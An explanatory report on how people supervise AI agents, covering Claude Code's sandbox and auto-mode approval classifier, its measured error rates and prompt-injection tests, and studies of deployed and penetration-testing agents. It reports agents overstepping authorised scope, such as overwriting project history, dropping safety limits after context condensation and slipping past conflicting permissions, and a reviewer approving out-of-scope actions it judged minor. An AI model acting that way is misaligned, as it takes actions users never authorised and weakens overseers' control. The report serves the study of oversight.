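Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Current versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan. Scripted runs, which may have no one available to answer approval requests, start in Manual mode. In these runs, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up a rule or program to approve it.

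### Restricting what a command can reach

Sandboxing reduces the need for approval by limiting the damage an action can do. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write only to the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. By default, they can still read most files on the computer. The operating system enforces the file limits, so they also apply to any program a command starts.

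The user can then choose between two settings. With auto-allow, commands run inside the sandbox without a prompt, and those that can't run there go through the usual permission process. With regular permissions, Claude Code still prompts the user before running sandboxed commands, so the sandbox adds protection but doesn't reduce the number of prompts.

A sandbox is a good substitute for approval when the work is local. If the testing agent damages its copy of the shop's code, the developer can restore it. A sandbox is a weaker substitute for the release, which has to reach the production servers. It also doesn't check whether the user wanted an action that its limits permit, so a sandboxed command can still delete the project folder. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The file-editing tools follow the permission rules instead, and when the agent controls the screen, it works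 on the real desktop.

By default, if the sandbox couldn't start, the version that Anthropic documented in May 2026 showed a warning and ran the commands without a sandbox. An organisation that relies on the sandbox instead of approval prompts would want to use the setting that turns this failure into an error.

### What auto mode's classifier receives and decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, partly because users were accepting 93 percent of permission prompts. In this mode, Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, except allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. It then lets through most file reads and edits inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action before it runs.

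The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the contents of CLAUDE.md, but not the agent's own explanations or the results that tools return. John Hughes writes in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the agent could otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that hostile instructions enter through tool results. But without this information, if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

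A decision takes up to two stages. First, a fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. It checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user has asked for.

By default, the classifier blocks production releases, mass deletion of cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The shop's agents could therefore fix and test the checkout without a prompt, but the classifier would block the release unless the developer had clearly asked for it. Under Anthropic's rules, an approval must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers only one action. A general request to clean up branches, for example, doesn't authorise a batch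 deletion. The classifier also blocks pushes if the developer has said "don't push", but that instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code starts asking the person again. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the first version ended the process at that point, while the current version blocks the action and lets the agent continue. If the classifier produces no usable verdict, the action does not run.

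Teams of agents need additional checks. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the task where a user's request would normally appear, so even an unauthorised task looks like something the user wanted. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts, its actions while it works, and its report before the first agent reads it. If the classifier finds a problem in the report, Claude Code issues a warning but still delivers the report.

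### Error rates in March and August 2026

An approver can wrongly block a harmless action or allow a harmful one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) added tests on different material to those in the first report.

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March: ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| March: real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% wrongly allowed |
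| March: synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% wrongly allowed |
| August: a dangerous command placed in each tester's session | 1,053 | 11% wrongly allowed |
| August: synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | Not stated | 12% wrongly allowed, then 7% after changes |
| August: prompt injections by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator | 720 attempts | None succeeded |

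In the March figures, adding the reasoning stage to the fast filter cut the share of ordinary calls wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent, but raised the share of unauthorised actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but overestimated what the user had authorised. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

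The miss rates of 17 percent in March and 11 percent in August come from different kinds of cases, so they don't show that the rate fell. The March test used 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, and judging them often meant deciding how far the user's permission went. The August test used commands that Anthropic had chosen because they were clearly dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053, while the human testers refused 143. Of these tests, only Apollo's measured the miss rate before and after a change. When Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across attacks that Anthropic had seen and others that Apollo had held back.

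Anthropic gave no new rate of wrongful blocks in August. The omission matters because an approver can always catch more harmful actions by blocking more actions overall. The closest figure comes from Gusto, a customer, where about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, but nobody reported how many of those blocks were justified.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. Because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without the classifier, the result is only limited evidence of the classifier's effectiveness.

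Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto-mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

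Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of language models, accepts part of Anthropic's case. In March, Willison (2026) preferred a deterministic sandbox that restricts files and network connections, and trusted it far more than prompt-based safeguards. By August, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that it would have allowed and wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. Later that month, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80 percent of the time.

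Anthropic's advice is more cautious than the headline comparison with human testers. In March it said auto mode was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

### Permissions that nobody wrote down

The independent test by Yang and colleagues produced much worse figures. Claude Code's classifier wrongly allowed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and wrongly blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. Codex wrongly allowed 78 of 84 and wrongly blocked 12 of 116, while Qwen Code wrongly allowed 28 of 35 and wrongly blocked 15 of 49. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones. The samples are small, and the verdicts vary between runs. When the researchers repeated the check on the same 24 actions, Claude Code's classifier wrongly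 allowed between 10 and 16 of them.

The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, which explains much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's. Anyone can see that a command to wipe a disk is dangerous, but deleting an old file looks fine unless the approver knows that it belongs to a colleague and that the user meant only their own files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read.

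Using stronger models did not solve this. Codex allowed 82 of the 84 actions with a more capable reviewer, compared with 77 in a repeat run with its usual reviewer. With a stronger model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Adding one sentence to each request stating the permitted scope greatly reduced both kinds of error. On the same recorded actions, wrongful approvals fell to 8 percent for Claude Code, 20 percent for Qwen Code and between 20 and 26 percent for Codex, and wrongful blocks fell to 2 or 3 percent. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, while those written by a busy developer might not be.

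Some errors remained because two triggers conflicted, and an estimate of damage overrode a limit the user had set. Codex's reviewer rates both how risky an action is and how clearly the user has authorised it. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged the effects to be small or reversible.

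Yang and colleagues recommend stating the scope in the request or in a standing policy, and asking the user when it is unclear. They did not measure how often an agent would need to ask. Auto mode, however, currently encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions unless the user's prompt or instructions call for them. For the discount bug, stating in one sentence which old records the agents may delete would probably prevent more mistakes than using a stronger model to check their actions.

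## How closely are agents supervised in development and in production?

AutoGen's modes, approval gates and Claude Code's permission settings give people many ways to supervise an agent, but their existence doesn't show how often people use them. Many assume that people supervise agents closely during development and step back once the agents are in production. Under that assumption, the shop's developer would approve every step for the first few weeks, see few mistakes, and then let the agents fix and release code alone.

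*A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (2025) compares a team of agents running fully automatically, with a person in the loop throughout, and with a person guiding it first and automation taking over later. Early guidance is useful because the agent that reviewed the team's work sometimes accepted output that was correctly formed but misleading, and a few human comments quickly showed the team what the person wanted. A mistaken comment at this stage can also spread through later work, so such a system needs a way to remove bad feedback from its memory.

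The reverse order is also plausible, because mistakes do far less harm in a test copy of the shop than in the live one. A developer might therefore let the agents run freely in development and add approval gates before production. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits this reverse order for systems that companies build and deploy. Individual users of coding agents, however, manually approve fewer actions as they gain experience. The available studies compare different systems or different users, so they can't show how supervision of a single system changes between its first prototype and routine use.

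### Loops and inherited errors in early systems

Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built multi-agent tools and used them at work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five had non-technical ones, such as product management. They had used AutoGen, Semantic Kernel and other frameworks for tasks including writing release notes, analysing suspected phishing emails and automating nurse checkups.

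The participants' designs ranged from AI-dominant to AI-assisted. In an AI-dominant design, specialised agents divide the work, communicate with each other and make decisions with little human input. One participant described agents that produced content for several media platforms, including the transcription, summaries and images. In an AI-assisted design, a person breaks down the task, directs the agents and keeps the prompts tightly structured. Several technical participants preferred this because it made the output more predictable, and one considered predictability especially important for high-stakes uses.

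Both kinds of design had problems, but two problems were worse when the agents worked alone. Agents sometimes got stuck in loops that added nothing to the task, and in an AI-dominant design these could continue until somebody noticed. Agents also passed errors to each other. In the shop, the testing agent might write a test that wrongly allows customers to combine two discount codes, and the coding agent would then change a correct checkout to pass it.

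A cap on automatic replies, like the one in AutoGen, eventually stops a loop, although AG2's default of 100 allows many wasted replies first. The cap does little about an inherited error, because the conversation looks normal and may finish well under the limit. Drawing on their participants' experience, Naik and colleagues call for human intervention at critical decisions, through "user-defined checkpoints" or "structured control points". For the discount bug, a useful checkpoint would come after the agents write down the discount rules and before they write any code.

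A checkpoint also has to show the person enough to judge the work. Participants in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) wanted developers to see the agents' inner workings so that they could trace bugs, and one wanted audit logs of every message between agents. For end users, one participant recommended higher-level summaries that build trust. Such summaries are reasonable interface design, but they could weaken supervision in production. If the developer checks a full log during testing and a shop manager later checks only a summary, the manager is less likely to notice an inherited error, even at the same checkpoint.

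*Designing with Multi-Agent Generative AI* (Naik, Toombs et al., 2025) and *Exploring Early Adopters' Use of AI Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Naik, Snellinger et al., 2025) cover how the employees designed, tested and deployed their tools. Both recommend balancing agent autonomy with human oversight. This advice is reasonable but too general to settle whether a developer should run a user proxy in ALWAYS mode during testing and switch it to NEVER for deployment.

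All four papers appear to draw on the same 13 interviews, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The tools were prototypes or used only by internal teams. The interviews are good evidence of what goes wrong when agents run without checkpoints, but weak evidence of how companies supervise agents that serve customers.

### Deployed agents take fewer steps alone

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or in pilots that served real users. The interviews took place between April and November 2025. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and based their main analysis on 86 systems in production or pilots, which they call deployed agents.

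Every survey question was optional, and 60 respondents with deployed agents reported how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes. For 68 percent it was about ten steps or fewer, and for 47 percent it was fewer than five. (The paper alternates between "at most" ten and "fewer than" ten for the 68 percent.)

Pan and colleagues also included prototypes, research systems and retired systems, for a total of 89 answers. This shifted the results towards longer runs because experimental systems were more likely to take tens of steps or to have no explicit limit. The larger sample includes the 60 deployed agents, so the difference between deployed and experimental systems must be greater than the difference between the two samples.

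This contradicts the common assumption, but it doesn't prove that teams tighten supervision when they deploy an agent. Prototypes with long autonomous runs may reach production less often, which would create the same gap without anybody changing a setting. The interviews do provide some evidence of deliberate tightening. Teams said they set step limits because the problem was complex, the agent's planning was unpredictable, and long runs took too much time.

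The step count also doesn't show how much control the person has, because it leaves out what they do when the agent stops. An agent that makes four searches and returns an answer could have the same count as one that makes four changes and asks for approval before the fifth.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had defined the sequence of work in advance. One agent for insurance claims always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It completes each step by itself but can't choose a different goal. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, and it confined the agent to a sandbox and checked the results automatically.

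Seventeen of the 20 teams had also written their own control software instead of using a framework such as LangGraph. Presumably most of them define the person's role in their own code, so a count of how often developers choose NEVER in AutoGen would be weak evidence about production. In the survey, by contrast, about 61 percent of respondents used a framework, but few people answered that question.

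### Limiting what the agent can change

The interviewed teams often relied on containment, which means restricting what an agent can affect. Pan and colleagues found four approaches:

- Six teams gave agents read-only access. For example, one agent investigates faults in running services and proposes a plan, but engineers carry it out.
- Three teams used sandboxes or simulated environments. A code migration agent makes and tests its changes in a copy of the system, and the changes go into the real code only after software checks.
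- One team put its own interface between the agent and the production tools, so the agent could request only the operations that the team had chosen to expose.
- One team gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it. This remained difficult, because the agent could get around the restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

With read-only access, the shop's deployment agent would prepare the release, and the developer would carry it out instead of approving it. The developer would have no approval prompt to accept out of habit, and the live shop would stay unchanged unless the developer acted. The developer could still run a bad command without reading it, but the agent couldn't run it alone.

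Many teams also release an agent within their own organization first, where mistakes usually do less harm and experts are nearby to correct them. In the survey, the main users were employees for 52 percent of deployed agents, outside customers for 40 percent, and other software for 8 percent. Agents that serve customers tend to have tighter restrictions, such as a fixed set of documents to search, a fixed order of actions, and mandatory human approval at critical steps. These teams apparently supervise an agent more strictly when its errors could harm more people.

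None of this requires a person to watch the agent continuously. Fifteen of the 20 systems covered in the interviews could run asynchronously, and some processed their requests hourly or overnight. Of these fifteen, seven included human review without tight deadlines, five ran as background processes, and three combined these patterns. Someone who checks an overnight batch in the morning can stop a bad result from going further, but can't interrupt the run that produced it.

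Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through professional networks and events for people who build agents, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. Companies also chose whether to take part. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, so the ten-step figure may have changed since. The study is more convincing on why teams limit their agents, because the reasons teams gave in interviews don't depend on the exact percentage.

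### Approval is rare in public workflow templates

n8n is a platform for automating office work. Many of its users aren't professional programmers, and they connect apps, language models and rules by arranging blocks on a screen. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public n8n workflow templates that include a language model.

They traced up to six connections from each model to any external action, such as sending an email or updating a database. They then classified each workflow by what came between the model and the action.

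| Between the model and an external action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software logic, such as a condition or format check | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| No detected check | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| A human approval or review step | 167 | 2.8% |
| No path to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.2% |

Some of these workflows have nothing to approve, but even among the 4,268 with a path from the model to an external action, only 3.9 percent have a human step. The classification rule was lenient in one respect, since a workflow counted as having a human step if even one of its paths went through a person.

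However, Tang and colleagues looked for explicit signs of human control, such as an approval block or the phrase "wait for approval", and could have missed less obvious ones. One of their examples sorts incoming Gmail messages and saves replies as drafts, so it needs no approval block because nothing goes out until the user presses send. The 2.8 percent figure is therefore probably lower than the true share of cases in which a person has the final decision.

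One template for publishing content includes a complete approval step. The model improves a submitted text, and the workflow sends it to a reviewer by Slack or email. The workflow publishes the text if the reviewer approves it and blocks it if the reviewer rejects it. If the request times out, it goes to a manager. This avoids treating a missing reply as approval, but requires involving another person.

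In one workflow template for invoices, Claude extracts the amounts and the vendor's name, then ordinary software repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. Only ambiguous cases go to a person on Slack, who can mark the invoice as paid, mark it as unpaid or archive it. The software checks mostly look for malformed, duplicate or inconsistent data, so if Claude misreads an amount and the result looks plausible, the workflow may update the database without human review.

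The n8n figure is far below the 36 percent of agent loops with human approval in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*. Both figures describe public designs, but the studies cover different kinds of work and use different definitions, so the gap doesn't show that office automation is that much less supervised than coding.

Public templates are often tutorials or demonstrations, and a company might add or remove approval steps before using one. The n8n study therefore can't establish how closely agents are supervised in production, but it does show that someone who copies a typical template will have to add a human check if they want one.

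### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

A company that builds an agent usually decides in advance how closely to supervise it, whereas someone using a coding agent can change the level of supervision from one session to the next. The most detailed evidence on these users comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which examines Claude Code and the API that other companies use to access Claude.

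According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users at the time had to approve every file write and shell command by default. They could turn this off with full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for those with around 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so one session can contain many turns.

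Anthropic interprets these trends as a change in how users supervise Claude. New users are in the loop, checking each action beforehand and rarely needing to interrupt. With experience, they move to being on the loop, letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and it would mean that a falling approval rate doesn't necessarily indicate neglect.

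The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a more sceptical view of the same figures, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even at a 9 percent interruption rate, 91 percent of turns pass without an interruption. In those turns, the user may have been watching and had no reason to act, or may not have been watching at all.

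The rise has other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Someone who approves actions by hand can also refuse a bad one at the prompt, whereas someone using auto-approve has to interrupt the agent. Part of the increase could therefore come from users interrupting to stop actions they would otherwise have refused at the prompt.

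The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience either. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also plots auto-approval and interruptions separately, so readers can't tell whether the people who approve everything automatically are also the ones who interrupt. Breaking down interruptions by approval setting would test Anthropic's interpretation much better.

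### Turn lengths and the "deployment overhang"

The median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Only one turn in a thousand exceeds that percentile, so the increase reflects unusually ambitious uses rather than typical use.

The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed to it, along with better models. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

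Anthropic's own staff intervened less over a similar period. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the most difficult internal tasks doubled. Claude itself judged how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

Anthropic concludes from these findings that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice. It compares the 99.9th-percentile turn, by then about 42 minutes, with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

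The two numbers measure different things, as Anthropic points out. METR's figure is the time a human would need for a task, which a model may finish much faster. METR also tested the model without human interaction or real consequences. A 45-second turn may only mean that the user asked for something small.

Even if the overhang is real, it isn't necessarily a mistake. A 50 percent success rate may be fine for an experiment that the developer can discard, but not for a checkout release. Some of the unused autonomy is probably a reasonable safety margin and some is probably due to habit or an inconvenient default, but Anthropic's measurements can't separate them.

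### When the agent stops by itself

Supervision can also start with the agent. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for its questions and for people's interruptions, and the most common were as follows.

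| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
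| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 11 percent of Claude's stops were requests for approval. More often, it stopped so that the person could choose an approach or supply information, which an approval gate doesn't provide for. People most often interrupted Claude to add context or correct it, but some were tired of waiting or already had what they needed. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how often people catch errors.

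Anthropic treats Claude's questions as a form of oversight but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary ones or stop at the wrong moments. Product features such as plan mode, which encourages questions, also affect how many Claude asks. Auto mode, now the default, discourages clarifying questions, so the February figures may overstate how often Claude Code consults its users today.

### Human involvement in 73 percent of tool calls

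To look beyond Claude Code, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which businesses and developers use to build their own products on Claude. It found some form of human involvement in 73 percent of the calls. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

Humans were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex work. Neither explanation is very reassuring, since complex tasks give an agent more opportunities to go wrong.

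Claude made these classifications by reading each tool call together with its instructions and conversation history. In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement that wasn't there. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating or analysing it. Anthropic therefore treats the human-involvement estimates as an upper bound.

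The figure could also be too low, because Claude has access only to what passes through the API. If the shop's deployment agent prepares a release and the shop's own software then sends it to a manager for approval, the tool call could look fully automated. So 73 percent is an upper bound only on the human involvement visible through the API, and the true figure could be higher if people review the work elsewhere.

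The sample also counts tool calls, not systems, so the 73 percent is not the share of deployed agents that have a human in the loop. A coding agent that edits a file 200 times affects the result far more than an agent that sends one email, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of all the calls.

The classifications do not distinguish real use from testing, which is their most important limitation for comparing development with production. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups of calls are security evaluations, and it can't tell whether an agent's financial trades took place. The API data therefore show how much human involvement is visible overall, but not whether that involvement rises or falls when a system goes live.

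Anthropic also had Claude rate risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Deploying bug fixes to production web applications, the job of the shop's deployment agent, averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, lower than deploying bug fixes. Anthropic intends these scores for comparing groups of actions, and the low risk score for trading is a good reason not to rely too much on any single score.

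Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Checking every action by hand at that level of use would take a lot of time, so people have a practical reason to approve fewer actions manually even if they don't trust the agent more. Both sets of Claude Code data come from before the change to auto mode, when manual approval was the default. Many users now start in auto mode and have to turn manual approval back on themselves.

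### Penetration testers still step in at key decisions

The most recent evidence comes from penetration testing, in which people attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Agents can do serious damage in this work. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, 159 of whom had used language-model tools for it in the previous year. Most of the 159 relied mainly on agents, especially general coding agents such as Claude Code, and fewer than 9 percent mainly used a chatbot.

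Among the 159 users, 86.8 percent reported that their tools still needed some human intervention.

| Intervention needed | Share of users |
|---|---|
| At key decision points | 69.2% |
| Frequently | 14.5% |
| Continuously | 3.1% |
| Never | 13.2% |

The preference for key decision points closely matches the checkpoints from the Microsoft interviews. Before basing further testing on the model's output, 74.8 percent of users substantially verified it.

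Users who delegated more of the work usually stayed involved. Sixty users mainly gave the agent a goal, a scope and some constraints, then let it plan and carry out many steps under supervision, and 46 of them still needed to intervene to some extent. The other 14 make up about two-thirds of all users who reported no intervention, so fully automated work does happen in this field, but mostly among people who delegate whole goals.

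The problems also changed with the amount of delegation. Among people who delegated whole goals, 43.3 percent listed straying outside the permitted scope as one of their most frequent problems, compared with 5.6 percent of those who used a model for local assistance. One respondent explained that the software can drop safety boundaries when it condenses a long session, and that the model may not follow them consistently even when they remain. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can lose instructions in the same way.

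Yu and colleagues also asked whether people should remain involved if a system were technically able to do the whole job. Of all 167 respondents, 85 percent said yes. Their most common reason was controlling risk and safety boundaries, which 65.5 percent of them chose, followed by verifying results at 53.5 percent. One respondent's team had slowed its move to full automation because the models were aggressive and hard to control, particularly on long tasks where the client's business had to keep running.

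These answers are self-reports from volunteers recruited through security communities and personal contacts, 38 percent of whom did not work in security-related jobs. Penetration testers also benefit professionally if people believe their work needs a human. Self-interest is less likely to explain their concern about scope, because the people who delegated the most were also the most likely to report scope as a problem.

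## How is human feedback used to judge an agent's performance?

When a person corrects an agent, they improve one piece of work. If someone saves the correction, it is also evidence of how well the agent performs. Teams use human feedback to steer a run in progress, score a finished run, or change the system afterwards. The same comment can serve all three purposes, but each has different requirements.

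Suppose the shop also builds a refund agent that reads a customer's request, looks up the order, applies the refund policy and drafts a decision. If a staff member notices the agent treating a broken kettle as a change of mind, they can steer it by correcting it mid-run, which has to happen quickly. Another staff member might score the finished decision by marking it as wrong. Scoring needs the same standard across many cases, including those where nothing looked suspicious. A developer might then change the system by adding a rule about faulty goods to the agent's instructions. To do that, the developer needs to know why the agent went wrong, which a score alone doesn't show.

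Human intervention during a run can distort the agent's score. If a staff member fixed a failing run halfway through, the final decision is joint work, and counting it as the agent's success overstates what the agent can do. People also correct the runs they happen to be watching, so their corrections aren't a random sample of the agent's mistakes.

Developers seldom retrain the model when they change the system. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams behind 20 production and pilot systems, and 14 of those systems used off-the-shelf models without further training. Developers of such systems use human feedback to revise prompts, rules and test cases. If they then rerun only the cases that prompted a change, a better score shows only that they fixed those cases, so it helps to keep some other cases aside for testing.

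### From reference answers to production samples

Before release, the shop's most experienced refund staff could take past requests and write down the correct decision, the amount and the policy clause for each. Developers call the resulting collection a golden set or benchmark set. Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in human resources, infrastructure and analytics, where teams start with a set of questions and answers, collect interactions from users, and add to the set with expert review.

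Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed, or 75 percent, had no such set and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. Of the other five, one had experts label the answers from scratch, and four assembled their sets from material such as test cases, logs and support tickets. Regulated fields have little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. In the survey, only 39 percent compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26 percent said that no meaningful baseline existed.

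Testers then read whole traces, the records of each run's messages, tool calls and results, because an agent can reach the right answer despite making mistakes. The refund agent might open the wrong order and still propose the correct amount because both kettles cost the same. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) labelled errors in the traces of agents that research a question over many steps. Errors made up 17.4 percent of the segments in failed runs and 6.3 percent in successful ones, so a tester who reads only failed runs would miss the errors in successful ones.

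Reading traces is slow, however. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which examined multi-agent industrial workflows, spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each trace. At that pace, 300 traces would take one person 40 to 60 hours.

In a pilot, staff use the agent on real requests and edit or overrule its drafts. Each edit gives the developers both the draft and a better version. An accepted draft is weaker evidence, since the person may not have thought much about it. The consequences of the agent's work can also take a long time to appear. Pan and colleagues describe insurance agents whose mistakes show up only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. A customer whom the shop wrongly refuses may complain after a month, or just never come back. Coding agents are an exception, because compilers and tests can check their work within minutes.

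People can't read every output once the agent is in production, so some teams have a language model score each one, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. In two of the interviewed systems, experts review the outputs where the judge's confidence is low, and staff check a random sample of the high-confidence ones. If the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day and the judge has low confidence on 80, experts would read those 80 and staff would read perhaps 30 of the other 920. A busy team could easily drop the random checks, but they are the only routine way to catch wrong decisions that the judge rates as correct with high confidence.

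Pan and colleagues also asked survey respondents which evaluation methods they used for deployed agents. Thirty-one people answered and could choose several.

| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Human review | 74% |
| LLM-as-a-judge | 52% |
| Rule-based checks | 42% |

About 39 percent combined a judge model with human review, and every interviewed team that used a judge also had people check outputs. The abstract says that 74 percent "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several answers, so the result doesn't show which method a team relies on most. With only 31 answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 57 to 86 percent, even if the sample were random. The category covers both experts scoring answers during development and engineers approving an agent's recommendation in production, so it partly counts approval gates.

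### What happened when a team asked experts for help

All of this assumes that experts have the time and know what to do. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot that advises teachers. The lead researcher joined the team, spent about 71 hours observing it, and interviewed the developers and teaching consultants. The chatbot was not an agent with tools, but its developers, like those who build agents, had to turn professional judgement into a test.

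The developers first wanted recordings of real consultations, but they dropped the idea because it would have required the teachers' consent and might have damaged the trust that the consultations depend on. They then staged conversations with four participants, but the transcripts were full of fillers and took too much work to clean. Finally, they built a simulated teacher that asked questions by text. Eighteen paid experts answered it in their own time and produced more than 130 dialogues.

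The workaround was sensible, but the experts found it repetitive. One expert worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time and got through only two or three conversations before the prompts began to repeat. The developers decided that the dialogues were useful for evaluation but too few for training, so they generated 1,000 synthetic ones modelled on them. They didn't have time to check the synthetic dialogues directly.

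The team ran three 90-minute workshops on the scoring criteria, each with two experts. The experts had to assess whether a judge model using the criteria would score the chatbot properly, but several kept returning to judging the chatbot itself. The experts couldn't change a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed, so they mostly made small edits to the wording. One expert asked for such live feedback, and others wanted to see the criteria beforehand.

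The developers then asked experts to rate the chatbot's conversations. This was too tedious because each rating required reading a full conversation, choosing the relevant criteria and writing a justification. The developers took over, thinking the workshops had taught them how an expert would rate. They also used a judge model and adjusted its prompt until its rankings came closer to the human ones, but adding to the prompt could shift its scores.

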